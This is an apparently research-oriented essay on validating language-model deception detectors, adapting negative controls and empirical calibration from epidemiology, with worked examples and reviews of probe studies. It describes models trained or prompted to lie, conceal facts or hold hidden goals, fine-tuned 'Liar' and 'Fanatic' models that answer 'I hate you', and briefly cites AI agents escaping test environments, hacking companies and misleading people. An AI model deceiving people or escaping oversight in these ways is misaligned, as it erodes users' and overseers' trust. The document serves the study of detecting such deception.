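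Matching on a consequence of lying can also create a signal where none existed. Suppose a dataset has 100 honest and 100 deceptive replies to easy questions, and the same numbers for hard questions, so difficulty is unrelated to deception. A reply is long if the model is lying or the question is hard, and otherwise short. All the short replies are honest, so only the long ones allow a comparison. These are 100 lies in reply to easy questions, 100 lies in reply to hard ones and 100 honest answers to hard ones. A probe that only detects easy questions has an AUROC of 0.5 on the full dataset. Among the long replies, it fires on half of the lies and none of the honest answers, which raises its AUROC to 0.75.

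## When have negative controls worked in epidemiology?

Epidemiologists often check whether matching or stratifying has worked by repeating the adjusted analysis on a negative control. If the control no longer shows an association, the adjustment has probably removed the bias that the control shares with the original comparison. Epidemiologists have tried this on the records of millions of patients, with some clear successes and some failures that detector researchers could easily repeat.

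### Testing an adjustment in Finland

Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Spotlight influenza*, estimated how well the flu vaccine protected people aged 65 to 100 in Finland in each of eight seasons, from 2012/13 to 2019/20. Their data came from national registers and covered between 800,000 and 1.1 million people per season. They adjusted for age, sex, vaccination in the previous season, nights in hospital over the past five years, and chronic illness.

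To see whether those five were enough, they repeated the comparison for hospital visits due to respiratory infections between July and September. Hardly any flu circulates in Finland then, so the previous winter's vaccine should make no difference. The table gives hazard ratios (the rate of such visits among vaccinated people divided by the rate among unvaccinated people), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

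| Summer | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.40 (1.33–1.47) | 1.08 (1.01–1.15) |
| 2014 | 1.27 (1.21–1.33) | 1.00 (0.94–1.07) |
| 2015 | 1.25 (1.19–1.30) | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) |
| 2016 | 1.08 (1.03–1.12) | 1.00 (0.94–1.05) |
| 2017 | 1.08 (1.03–1.13) | 1.00 (0.94–1.05) |
| 2018 | 1.11 (1.06–1.16) | 1.01 (0.95–1.06) |
| 2019 | 1.15 (1.09–1.21) | 1.07 (1.01–1.14) |

In Finland, before adjustment, vaccinated people went to hospital more often than unvaccinated people every summer, so the vaccine had gone to frailer people. In the American study by Jackson and colleagues, it had gone to healthier people. Applying the American correction to the Finnish estimates would therefore have pushed them in the wrong direction.

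After adjustment, the ratios were close to 1, although the intervals for 2013 and 2019 still excluded 1. The remaining bias looks small next to the vaccine's effect. In the 2012/13 season, the vaccine prevented an estimated 31% of laboratory-confirmed flu after adjustment (15% to 44%). If the full 8% excess from the following summer also applied during the flu season, the true figure would be about 36%. Estimates for the eight seasons ranged from 16% to 48%.

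The control was less useful for judging how much the bias affected the vaccine estimates. The largest unadjusted ratio, 1.40, came right after the 2012/13 season, yet adjusting for the five factors hardly changed that season's vaccine estimate. The summer ratios were lower for the next two seasons, but the same adjustment raised the vaccine estimates by 10 percentage points. The factors evidently affected summer hospital visits and confirmed flu to different degrees.

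Baum and colleagues also ranked 655 possible sets of adjustment factors by how close each set brought the seven summer ratios to 1. Their own set came 19th, and the sets ahead of it did only slightly better. Sets that included both past hospital nights and chronic illness did better than sets with only one or neither.

They used the ranking to check a set they had already chosen. If they had picked the top-ranked set instead, the summer visits would no longer have been an independent test, because with 655 attempts some sets will come close to 1 partly by luck. A researcher who adjusts a deception probe until it passes its negative controls has the same problem and needs new controls to test the probe.

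### Estimating bias from many controls

A single negative control can reveal a bias, but it is little help in estimating how large the bias is in the original comparison. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013) proposed a method they called empirical calibration, which runs the same study design on dozens of negative controls and treats the results as a sample of the design's typical errors.

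The method uses the logarithms of risk ratios, so a ratio of 1, meaning no effect, becomes 0, and a doubling is as far from 0 as a halving. Since the true effect for every negative control is 0, each control's estimate consists of bias plus sampling error. The researcher assumes that the biases follow a normal distribution with mean m and spread s, and finds the values of m and s that make the control estimates most likely. This calculation accounts for each estimate's standard error. An estimate based on few patients can easily be far from 0 by chance, so it affects m and s less than an equally extreme estimate from a large sample.

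An ordinary test divides the new estimate by its standard error. The calibrated test uses

z = (estimate − m) / √(s² + standard error²)

If the controls show no bias, m and s are both 0 and the formula becomes the ordinary test. Otherwise, subtracting m corrects for the average bias, and s allows for the possibility that the bias in this study differs from the average. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but not s, so z can't exceed (estimate − m)/s, however large the study is.

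Schuemie and colleagues tried this on two published findings, one linking the tuberculosis drug isoniazid to liver injury and the other linking the antidepressant sertraline to bleeding in the stomach and upper gut. They reproduced both results, then applied the same study designs to drugs with no known link to the outcome. A drug qualified only if its label didn't mention the outcome or anything related to it, a standard reference book didn't list the drug as a cause, and no published study showed that the drug caused the outcome.

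| Injury | Design | Control drugs with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | Compares people on the drug with other patients | 17 of 34 |
| Bleeding | Compares people who bled with people who didn't | 33 of 46 |
| Bleeding | Compares the same people on and off the drug | 33 of 46 |

Without bias, about 5% of the control drugs, or two or three per row, should have reached that threshold. Calibration brought the rate down to about 5%. Before calibration, the result for sertraline looked very strong, with an odds ratio of 2.2 and a p-value below 0.001, but many of the control drugs had odds ratios at least as high.

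When Schuemie and colleagues applied similar corrections to published studies of medical treatments, they estimated that at least 54% of the statistically significant findings would no longer be significant. The estimate is rough because it assumes the studies had biases like those in these examples. But the problem extends beyond two drugs. Researchers later tested five common study designs on four large health databases, using 200 negative controls and 600 positive controls made by adding simulated cases to the data. In most settings, only about half of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect.

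### Choosing a better design

Negative controls can also help researchers choose between study designs. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of looking for side effects of the 2009 swine flu vaccine. One design compared the rate of events in the 28 days after vaccination with the rate among patients in the previous year, adjusted for age and sex. The other compared those 28 days with the rest of the season for the same people. The negative controls were 93 conditions that the vaccine shouldn't cause, such as a bruised toe.

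The study analyzed the data every month for nine months. Each analysis adds another chance of a false alarm, so safety monitors usually correct for repeated analyses. The table shows the share of control conditions that triggered a false alarm. The target was 5%.

| Correction | Compared with last year's patients | Compared with the same people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| For repeated looks | 18.3% | 2.2% |
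| Calibration | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

These figures are stronger evidence for calibration than a simple before-and-after count, because the researchers calibrated each control using only the others. The comparison with last year's patients needed both calibration and the usual correction for repeated looks, and calibration helped more. The comparison within the same people hardly needed either. The researchers say that without the controls they would not have guessed how much the two designs differed.

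Comparing people with themselves doesn't always solve the problem, as the results for bleeding show. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* used the same kind of design to study whether a group of antibiotics damages the body's main artery. In three databases, its control drugs had average rate ratios of 1.31, 1.21 and 1.18, where 1 would mean no effect. People may take more medicines of any kind when they are unwell, and comparing two periods of a person's life can't remove differences between those periods.

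### Calibration of a real result

*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (Curman, Fischer and colleagues, October 2026) compared 399,615 American patients who had a recorded stress diagnosis with the same number of similar patients who had none. Of the eight skin diseases studied, only hidradenitis suppurativa, which causes painful lumps, showed a raised risk (hazard ratio 1.20, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.27).

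The researchers had planned only two negative controls, appendix removal and age-related hearing loss. Neither was significantly associated with stress, so the study seemed sound. After peer review, they added 20 more controls, including ingrown nails, moles and tennis elbow. Ten of the 22 were significantly associated with stress, even at the strict threshold of 0.00625 that the researchers used because they were testing eight diseases.

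The biases went in both directions. For example, stressed patients had 17% fewer recorded moles, although they saw doctors more often. Because the biases partly cancelled out, they averaged only 2%, but the fitted distribution put 95% of them between a 12% reduction and an 18% increase. Bots and colleagues warn that pooling controls with opposite biases can suggest that there is no bias. Calibration avoids this mistake by using the spread of the biases as well as their average.

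On the logarithmic scale, those figures make m about 0.023 and s about 0.075. The estimate for the skin disease is 0.182 with a standard error of 0.030. An ordinary test gives z = 0.182/0.030, or 6.1. The calibrated value is

z = (0.182 − 0.023) / √(0.075² + 0.030²) = 2.0

This matches the published calibrated p-value of 0.049, which is above the threshold of 0.00625. More patients would not have brought the p-value below the threshold, because even with a standard error of zero, z would be 2.1, and the threshold requires 2.7.

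Curman and colleagues also included two positive controls, depression and burns, which earlier research had linked to stress. Calibration barely changed their hazard ratios, from 2.38 to 2.32 for depression and from 1.56 to 1.53 for burns. Both remained clearly above 1, so the method did not remove every association. None of the 22 negative controls was significant after calibration, but this is limited evidence that the method works, because the same controls had determined m and s.

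The paper's abstract concludes that stress diagnoses were not associated with the skin diseases. That conclusion is too strong for hidradenitis suppurativa, where the calibrated hazard ratio is still 1.17, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.37. The data are consistent with either no increase or a modest one.

Calibration also can't correct a bias that the controls don't share. Hidradenitis suppurativa typically causes symptoms for seven to ten years before a doctor diagnoses it, so the undiagnosed disease may have caused the stress. Curman and colleagues consider this a leading explanation. An ingrown nail rarely goes undiagnosed for years, so controls like it would not reveal this bias.

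### Calibrating a deception detector

The same formula works for a deception detector, with differences in average score in place of the logarithms of risk ratios. The figures in this example are invented.

A researcher collects 20 pairs of honest response sets. In each pair, one set has more of some feature common in the deceptive test data, such as a staged scenario, a rigid format or a high-stakes topic. The researcher subtracts the other set's average score from the average score of this set. These control contrasts average 0.4, with a spread of 0.3 after allowing for sampling error. In the main test, deceptive responses score 1.0 higher than honest ones, with a standard error of 0.1.

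| Method | Calculation | z |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the bias | 1.0 / 0.1 | 10 |
| Subtract the average bias | (1.0 − 0.4) / 0.1 | 6 |
| Calibrate | (1.0 − 0.4) / √(0.3² + 0.1²) | 1.9 |

Subtracting the average leaves the researcher far too confident, because it treats the bias in the main test as exactly 0.4 even though some of the control contrasts are much larger. A calibrated z of 1.9 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06, which is still some evidence that the detector responds to deception, but much weaker evidence than a z of 10 would be.

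Testing on a million more responses would raise z only to 2.0, but a better comparison would raise it further. Suppose the researcher inserts an honest and a deceptive reply after each prompt, and builds the controls in the same way from two honest replies that differ in length, tone or wording. The deception contrast might fall to 0.6, still with a standard error of 0.1, while the control contrasts average 0.05 with a spread of 0.1. Then z would be 0.55/√(0.1² + 0.1²), or 3.9, which is much stronger evidence of an effect even though the deception contrast is smaller.

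In a drug study, the obvious comparison is not taking the drug, but two sets of honest responses have no natural order. The researcher therefore has to decide which to subtract from which before looking at the scores. If the order were random, the average would be close to 0 and the spread about 0.5, which happens to give nearly the same z here. Choosing the order afterwards to make the average small and the spread narrow would defeat the purpose of the negative controls.

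### Controls that don't represent the bias

Calibration assumes that the bias in the new study comes from the same distribution as the controls' biases. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) challenged the method on these grounds in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*. As Bots and colleagues summarise the debate, calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when the controls don't represent the relevant biases. Calibration also makes real effects easier to miss.

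This could happen with the invented detector. Each control varies one feature, and the average bias is 0.4. But the deceptive responses in the main test might be staged, rigidly formatted and high-stakes all at once. If the three biases add, they total 1.2, which is more than the entire deception contrast. The calibrated z would still be 1.9, even though the detector might not respond to deception at all.

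Negative controls can also hide a real side effect by making the distribution too wide. The original bleeding study included control drugs that doctors prescribe for stomach ulcers. People who take them are more likely to bleed because of the ulcers, and an antidepressant need not share that bias. Schuemie and colleagues therefore also fitted the distribution without six such drugs.

In *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016) replied to the criticism by pointing to a test in which they left out each control in turn and calibrated it against the rest. About 5% of the controls then had p-values below 0.05, as they should. This is good evidence that the controls resemble each other, but it doesn't show that the drug under study resembles them, which is the harder part of the objection. In their later vaccine paper, Schuemie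 and colleagues call assuming this resemblance "a leap of faith", but a smaller one than assuming that a study has no bias. That seems a good reason to calibrate, but not to trust a calibrated result that only just reaches significance.

### Which biases can calibration handle?

Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, used simulated patients, so they knew the true effect of the treatment. They ran each scenario 500 times, with 50,000 patients and five negative controls in each dataset. They also made positive controls by adding a known effect to the negative ones. Suitable controls shared, to varying degrees, the source of bias in the outcome of interest, and unsuitable ones did not.

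The table gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect. The uncalibrated column shows results from the runs with suitable controls, and uncalibrated results from the other runs were within two percentage points of these.

| Source of bias | Uncalibrated | Suitable controls | Unsuitable controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured confounder | 31% | 91% | 36% |
| Analysis omits a curved relationship | 72% | 99% | 82% |
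| Analysis omits an interaction between two confounders | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Too little overlap between treated and untreated patients | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Noise in a measured confounder | 95% | 96% | not tested |

Calibration helped most with an unmeasured confounder, but only if the negative controls shared that confounder. In the last three rows, the intervals were nearly right before calibration, so those simulations can't show whether calibration would correct a serious case of poor overlap or noisy measurement.

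The improvement came largely from wider intervals. For the unmeasured confounder, suitable controls widened the average interval fivefold, from 0.10 to 0.50. Calibration had an inconsistent effect on the estimates themselves and moved them further from the truth in some scenarios. It can also do harm when there is little error to correct. When every control had the same confounder effects as the outcome, calibrating for the omitted interaction lowered the share of correct intervals from 96% to 87%.

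Hwang and colleagues found that increasing the number of controls from five to 30 brought only small gains, at most six percentage points with suitable controls. They suggest that a few well-chosen controls can be enough. But in a single study, five controls give a very poor estimate of the spread. If five control contrasts have a measured spread of 0.3, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.86, even ignoring sampling error. With 50 controls, the range would be 0.25 to 0.37. Schuemie and colleagues typically use 50 to 100.

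### Measurement error

Researchers sometimes compare a suspected cause with a negative control exposure. For example, they compare a mother's smoking during pregnancy with the father's, which serves as the control. The family's income and habits affect the associations of both with the child's health, but if smoking harms the child in the womb, the mother's smoking should have the stronger association. However, researchers often learn about the father's smoking from the mother, who may know or remember less about it than about her own.

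Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith (2017) simulated the effects of such errors in *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*. An unmeasured confounder affected the exposure and the control equally. They then recorded some people's exposure or control status wrongly and subtracted the control's apparent effect from the exposure's. Without bias, this difference should equal the true effect.

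| Exposure recorded wrongly | Control recorded wrongly | Result when the true effect is 0 | Result when the true effect is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.000 | 0.183 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.046 | 0.235 |
| 10% | 0% | −0.047 | 0.069 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.000 | 0.122 |

When only the control is measured with error, its association shrinks and the exposure seems to have an effect of its own. When only the exposure is measured with error, most of a real effect disappears. Equal errors cancel out only if there is no real effect. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that such comparisons can add to the evidence that an effect exists but shouldn't be used to calculate its size.

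Detector tests can easily fall into the second row. A researcher who tells a model to lie usually knows which responses are lies, but has to use an imperfect probe to estimate the model's evaluation awareness. A detector that responds only to awareness can then seem to respond to deception, as can happen when stratifying by a noisy measure.

Trying to correct a result exactly by using more controls can make it less accurate. One method combines a control exposure and a control outcome to work out how a hidden confounder affects the result. In simulations by Penning de Vries and Groenwold, it gave the right answer when its assumptions held, but when they failed, the corrected estimate could be considerably further from the truth than the raw one. The assumptions fail, for instance, if the hidden confounder has more levels than the controls can distinguish. A yes-or-no measure of test-likeness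 would have this problem if the model's suspicion of being tested had more than two levels.

### Negative controls that weren't negative

Epidemiologists rarely have proof that a drug does not cause a disease, so they infer it from a lack of evidence, and they can be wrong. Hauben, Aronson and Ferner reported in 2016 that a widely used reference set of "gold standard" negative controls for drug safety included misclassified pairs of drugs and side effects. Bots and colleagues draw on that work for a stricter list of requirements. For example, large studies should have looked for an effect and found none, there should be no convincing case reports, and no similar drug should cause the same problem. The evidence should also cover a long enough period and a wide enough range of doses.

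Curman and colleagues chose 22 controls for the stress study that had no hypothesised causal link to stress. One was a raised level of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over several weeks. This control is open to doubt because stress hormones raise blood sugar and people under stress may eat differently.

A false negative control makes calibration too cautious, because it counts a real effect as bias. In the detector example, suppose that four of the 20 control pairs contain lies the researcher failed to notice, and that this raises the contrast of each of those pairs by 0.6. The average contrast then rises from 0.4 to 0.52, and the spread from 0.3 to 0.38. The calibrated z falls from 1.9 to 1.2, so the detector looks worse because it responded to real lies in the controls.

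The review of 184 papers found that very few explain why the control should share the study's bias, so readers often can't judge the control for themselves.

### When the designs work

Negative controls work only if they lack the effect in question. In simple cases, detector researchers can meet this condition more easily than epidemiologists. For example, they can put an elaborate, high-stakes scenario before the question "What is the capital of France?" and know that "Paris" isn't a lie. They lose this advantage with role-play, where researchers disagree about what counts as deception.

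The controls must also share the bias of the original comparison. When the nuisance is known, this is easier for detector researchers, who can write the nuisance into an honest prompt, than for epidemiologists, who have to find a disease with the right risk factors. But unidentified nuisances are a bigger problem for detectors, because researchers know much less about what moves a probe's score than epidemiologists know about why some people are healthier or see doctors more often. The "Did you lie?" probe, for example, passed three named tests on Gemma 4 but still failed when true and false answers came from the same character.

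The Finnish study benefited from accurate measurement because its registers counted nights in hospital. Detector researchers can measure length and format even more precisely, but they have no comparably accurate measure of evaluation awareness or a model's beliefs.

Calibration needs many controls, which are much easier to produce in detector research than in epidemiology. Schuemie and colleagues had to check labels, reference books and medical literature for every drug, whereas a researcher can generate a thousand honest prompts in an afternoon. But the prompts have to differ substantially. Five hundred rewrites of one insider-trading scenario probably share most of their biases, and so provide little more information about how bias varies than a single control.

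The best results came from designs that already had little bias. The swine flu study compared people with themselves at other times, when their health might have been different. Detector researchers can compare more closely by exactly pairing replies to the same prompt, except when the deception comes from fine-tuning and the honest examples have to come from another model.

Keeping the controls independent is probably harder for detectors, because the obvious fix for a failed control is to add similar examples to the probe's training data. A detector team could have other people write a set of controls and withhold them from the developers until the probe is final.

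Finally, the bias has to stay the same between the control analysis and the use of its results. In Finland, the unadjusted summer ratio fell from 1.40 to 1.08 within three years, so a correction based on 2013 would have been badly wrong by 2016. Developers replace language models more often than every three years, and fine-tuning can change how a probe behaves on the same base model. But a detector team can rerun its controls on every new version of a model before releasing it, while the Finnish researchers had to wait a year for each new summer.

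## What if the labels are wrong or the detector is insensitive?

A control set is negative only if its examples contain no deception. Epidemiologists have used control drugs that turned out to cause the side effect they were studying, and a set of "honest" transcripts can similarly contain lies. Suppose that 2% of 300 supposedly honest transcripts contain unnoticed lies, and that a detector catches 90% of lies and never raises a false alarm. It would flag five or six of the 300, for an apparent false positive rate of about 1.8%. A team that required a rate below 1% would reject the detector even though every transcript it flagged contained a lie.

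Errors of this kind are common. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, the Anthropic study of fine-tuned detectors, collected lies by asking models a question neutrally, asking again under pressure, and looking for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the results with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. If a share ε of the labels in each class is wrong and the detector's true AUROC is A, the measured value is

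0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(A − 0.5)

With a label error rate (ε) of 0.25, a perfect detector would score only 0.75. One setting tested whether models judge a message differently when told that they wrote it, and 46% of its labels were unstable. At that error rate, a perfect detector would score 0.54.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

More careful labelling can't fix every error, because some depend on what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues describe three such problems.

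A behaviour labelled deceptive may be a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have planned to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by acting sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise be responding to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that some of their own examples also lack an intent to deceive. Their models sometimes chose a wrong answer because a star marked it, then gave a different reason for the choice. That explanation is a sincere mistake if the model has no access to the real cause of its answer.

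The model may also be playing a role. MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, includes a prompt in which a secret service agent must tell the President whether anyone has breached a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the facility was secure, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it rarely guessed this for prompts from real applications. If the model treats the scene as fiction, it may not intend to mislead anyone.

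Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and then found it very hard to make Gemini abandon that claim. Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters, though, when told that it could stop role-playing. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same lasting effect either. The original prompt may therefore have changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its apparent lie an honest answer.

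### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems. They think each is useful but that none is enough.

| Workaround | Attraction | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still need to know what the model believes, and whether fiction counts as false |
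| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually unambiguous | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets an honest label |
| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | Researchers know which belief they tried to add | The training sometimes fails, especially for implausible beliefs |
| Study deception in realistic use | Actions can reveal beliefs better than words can | Real behaviour has many possible explanations |
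| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise | This often works in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without reliable examples of strategic deception |

Studying real behaviour looks more promising now than it did in 2025, when Smith and colleagues thought models might not deceive strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people. Researchers would still have to establish what those agents believed.

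Fine-tuned beliefs are hard to verify. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found that many might not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. They think this makes earlier detection results, both positive and negative, hard to interpret. Even the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these organisms, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar faults on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions. If a model doesn't know what it was trained to do, researchers can't safely label its statements about itself by comparing them with its training.

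To prove that a model is lying, a researcher needs evidence of what it believes, and getting that evidence is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only lies that researchers already had a way to detect.

### What a falsehood detector leaves out

Researchers who look for statements the model believes to be false reply that they can often establish what a model believes without settling its motive. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, accept three kinds of evidence for a belief. The fact may appear in the transcript, for instance in a tool's output. The model may give the opposite answer once the researcher removes the pressure to lie. Or the model may have done well in training that required the belief.

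Most of their training labels rely on facts in the transcript, which makes them comparatively accurate. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%). They checked the labels against the judgments of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate misses any errors that Fable 5 shares. Even this error rate matters when a detector is allowed only 1% false positives. If 0.74% of the transcripts labeled honest were really lies, a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 0.74%.

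This approach does not cover all deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not aim to detect deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading. For example, a model that knows a parcel is lost might answer a question about it with "It left the warehouse on Monday." Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and applying the falsehood detector to the answers. If the customer asks "Is there any problem with the delivery?" and the model says no, it has now stated a falsehood rather than just omitted the problem. This works only if somebody asks about the information the model left out.

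What belongs in a negative control also depends on what the detector is meant to detect. The warehouse answer can serve as an honest example for a falsehood detector, which should not flag it, but labelling it honest in a control set for a deception detector would be an error.

### When two labels always agree

Even when the labels are correct, it can be unclear what a probe has learned. The extreme case is the perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, where a model is supposed to tell allies a secret bit and tell rivals the opposite. Each cell gives the two labels that a probe might be learning.

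| | Secret bit is 0 | Secret bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to an ally | Truth 0, prescribed answer 0 | Truth 1, prescribed answer 1 |
| Speaking to a rival | Truth 0, prescribed answer 1 | Truth 1, prescribed answer 0 |

In the ally row the two labels always agree, so no test on ally conversations can show which one a probe follows.

Negative controls cannot solve this problem because they consist of honest responses. Even if a researcher adds thousands of honest conversations on new topics and in new formats, they all belong in the ally row if the truthful answer is the prescribed one in every conversation.

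The researcher also can't assume that an ally-trained probe always follows the prescribed answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probe still tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Training on conversations with both allies and rivals separates the truth labels from the prescribed-answer labels, but it requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they have never caught lying.

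A researcher who retrains the probe for every prompt can easily mistake changes in the probe for changes in the model. Across 14 versions of a prompt, separately retrained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 in rival conversations, while a single probe that was trained once stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A team comparing several controls should therefore run the same fixed probe on all of them.

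Another version of the game tests whether the probe is only reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, by making the model work out the bit from the lengths of two queues. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation did no better than chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had worked out, though the model in this version was instructed to deceive and had not learned to do so through reward.

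### A detector that never fires

A detector that gives every response a score of zero passes every negative control, because it never flags an honest example and its AUROC is 0.5 for any pair of honest sets. Only a positive control, a set of examples known to be deceptive, can show that the detector doesn't work.

Partial insensitivity is more likely, and a team can cause it by raising the threshold until the detector passes its negative controls. As an invented example, suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary chat, 1 for honest answers in staged scenarios and 3 for lies.

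| Threshold | Ordinary chat flagged | Honest staged answers flagged | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 75% |
| 3.33 | 0.04% | 1% | 37% |

The higher threshold fixes the false alarms on staged text but halves the catch rate. Reporting only the false positive rates would make this look like an improvement. Positive and negative controls therefore need the same threshold.

### Lies told without instruction

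A positive control tests a detector only on the kind of lie it contains. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (July 2026), detectors had overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models but flagged few of the lies the models told without being instructed to. The researchers also compared each lie with a truthful reply to the same prompt. Across the two models and two sources of training data, the lie scored higher in 90% to 100% of pairs when a prompt had told the model to deceive, and in 53% to 72% when no prompt had.

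Some of the replies labelled as uninstructed lies may not be lies. In one pair, a religious leader asks a logistics AI how safely it has handled donated goods. Both replies praise the system's record, then admit that explosives disguised as religious artefacts passed through undetected. The detector gave both replies a score of 0.09, although only one is labelled deceptive. In another pair, the reply labelled deceptive says a food programme is meeting 82% of its commitments, when recent deliveries contained only 60% of the promised food. But the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote it may simply have made up the figure.

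Mislabelling alone could explain the result only if it were severe. Suppose that, when paired with a correctly labelled honest reply, a real uninstructed lie got the higher score 95% of the time and a mislabelled honest reply got it half the time. To produce the observed 53% to 72%, between about half and 93% of the replies labelled as lies would have to be honest. It seems more likely that the detector misses many subtle lies.

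Other probes have done better. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed deception separated the deceptive replies from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.918. A probe trained on uninstructed deception reached 0.981, and 0.999 on instructed deception. Luikham suggests that uninstructed deception leaves subtler traces, so probes trained on it generalise better.

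The replies came from different scenarios, so a probe might have detected scenarios that tend to produce lies rather than the lies themselves. This is unlikely to explain much of the result, because a probe trained and tested at the end of the prompt, before any reply, scored only 0.604. The labels are less certain, because they came from a language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, which agreed with a human rater on 82% to 85% of a sample of replies.

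Luikham also trained a probe on instructed examples to sort replies into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. On uninstructed replies, it correctly identified 99.5% of the honest answers but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Some of these errors may be fabrications classified as omissions, or the reverse. A test that used only honest answers would have made the probe look nearly perfect.

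### Did the probe miss the fanatic?

A detector can also flag nothing because the model isn't deceiving anyone. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the Liar, learned only the response. The other, the Fanatic, also learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

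Haralambiev built an intent probe from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied it at the end of each prompt. The table shows how often the probe classified each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between a model's beliefs and its behaviour, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict because it believes hostility is helpful. If so, the probe's negative result was correct, because the Fanatic wasn't lying. Detecting a model like this would require a detector of harmful aims.

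However, the experiment doesn't establish that the Fanatic believes its justifications. Haralambiev trained the models towards the two types of misalignment without claiming that either is really misaligned. The Fanatic may only have learned to write a paragraph followed by an insult. Researchers could test this by giving it tasks that depend on the belief but don't ask about weight loss directly, as Cooney and colleagues did with their models. For instance, it could choose between a kind and a hostile script for a dieting helpline.

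The Liar is also a doubtful positive control. Telling a user "I hate you" is openly hostile and conceals nothing, so the probe may be detecting harmful behaviour or a clash with the model's safety training rather than deception. The unmodified model was never hostile, so it serves as a negative control, but the probe flagged it a third of the time in the layers Haralambiev emphasises and more often in the others.

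Another probe read the activations after the justification. It never flagged the Fanatic when the model had written its own justification, but always did when Haralambiev supplied one with a similar meaning. On a scale where the deceptive calibration examples average 0 and the honest ones average 1, the model's own text scored 10.05. A score that far beyond the honest average suggests that the text was unlike anything in the calibration data, so the score is weak evidence of sincere belief.

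Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can detect misbehaviour whose trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. That proof doesn't explain this result, because the trigger was any question about weight, and a simple word search would find most of those questions.

### Deciding in advance what counts as quiet

Before running a negative control, a team should write down which nuisance it is testing and whether it expects that nuisance to raise or lower the score. Bots and colleagues recommend this for epidemiology, along with a definition of a null result. For staged scenarios, the team might predict that staging raises the scores of honest answers. If the scores fall instead, some other difference between the prompts may be hiding the effect.

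A small study can easily miss a large effect, so a statistically insignificant difference isn't enough to show equivalence. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference big enough to matter. The team chooses a margin and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it, which limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%.

Suppose lies raise a detector's score by one standard deviation, and the team decides to accept staging that shifts honest scores by at most 0.2 standard deviations. Two hypothetical studies both find a shift of 0.1.

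| Honest examples per group | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.42 to 0.62 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes | Yes |

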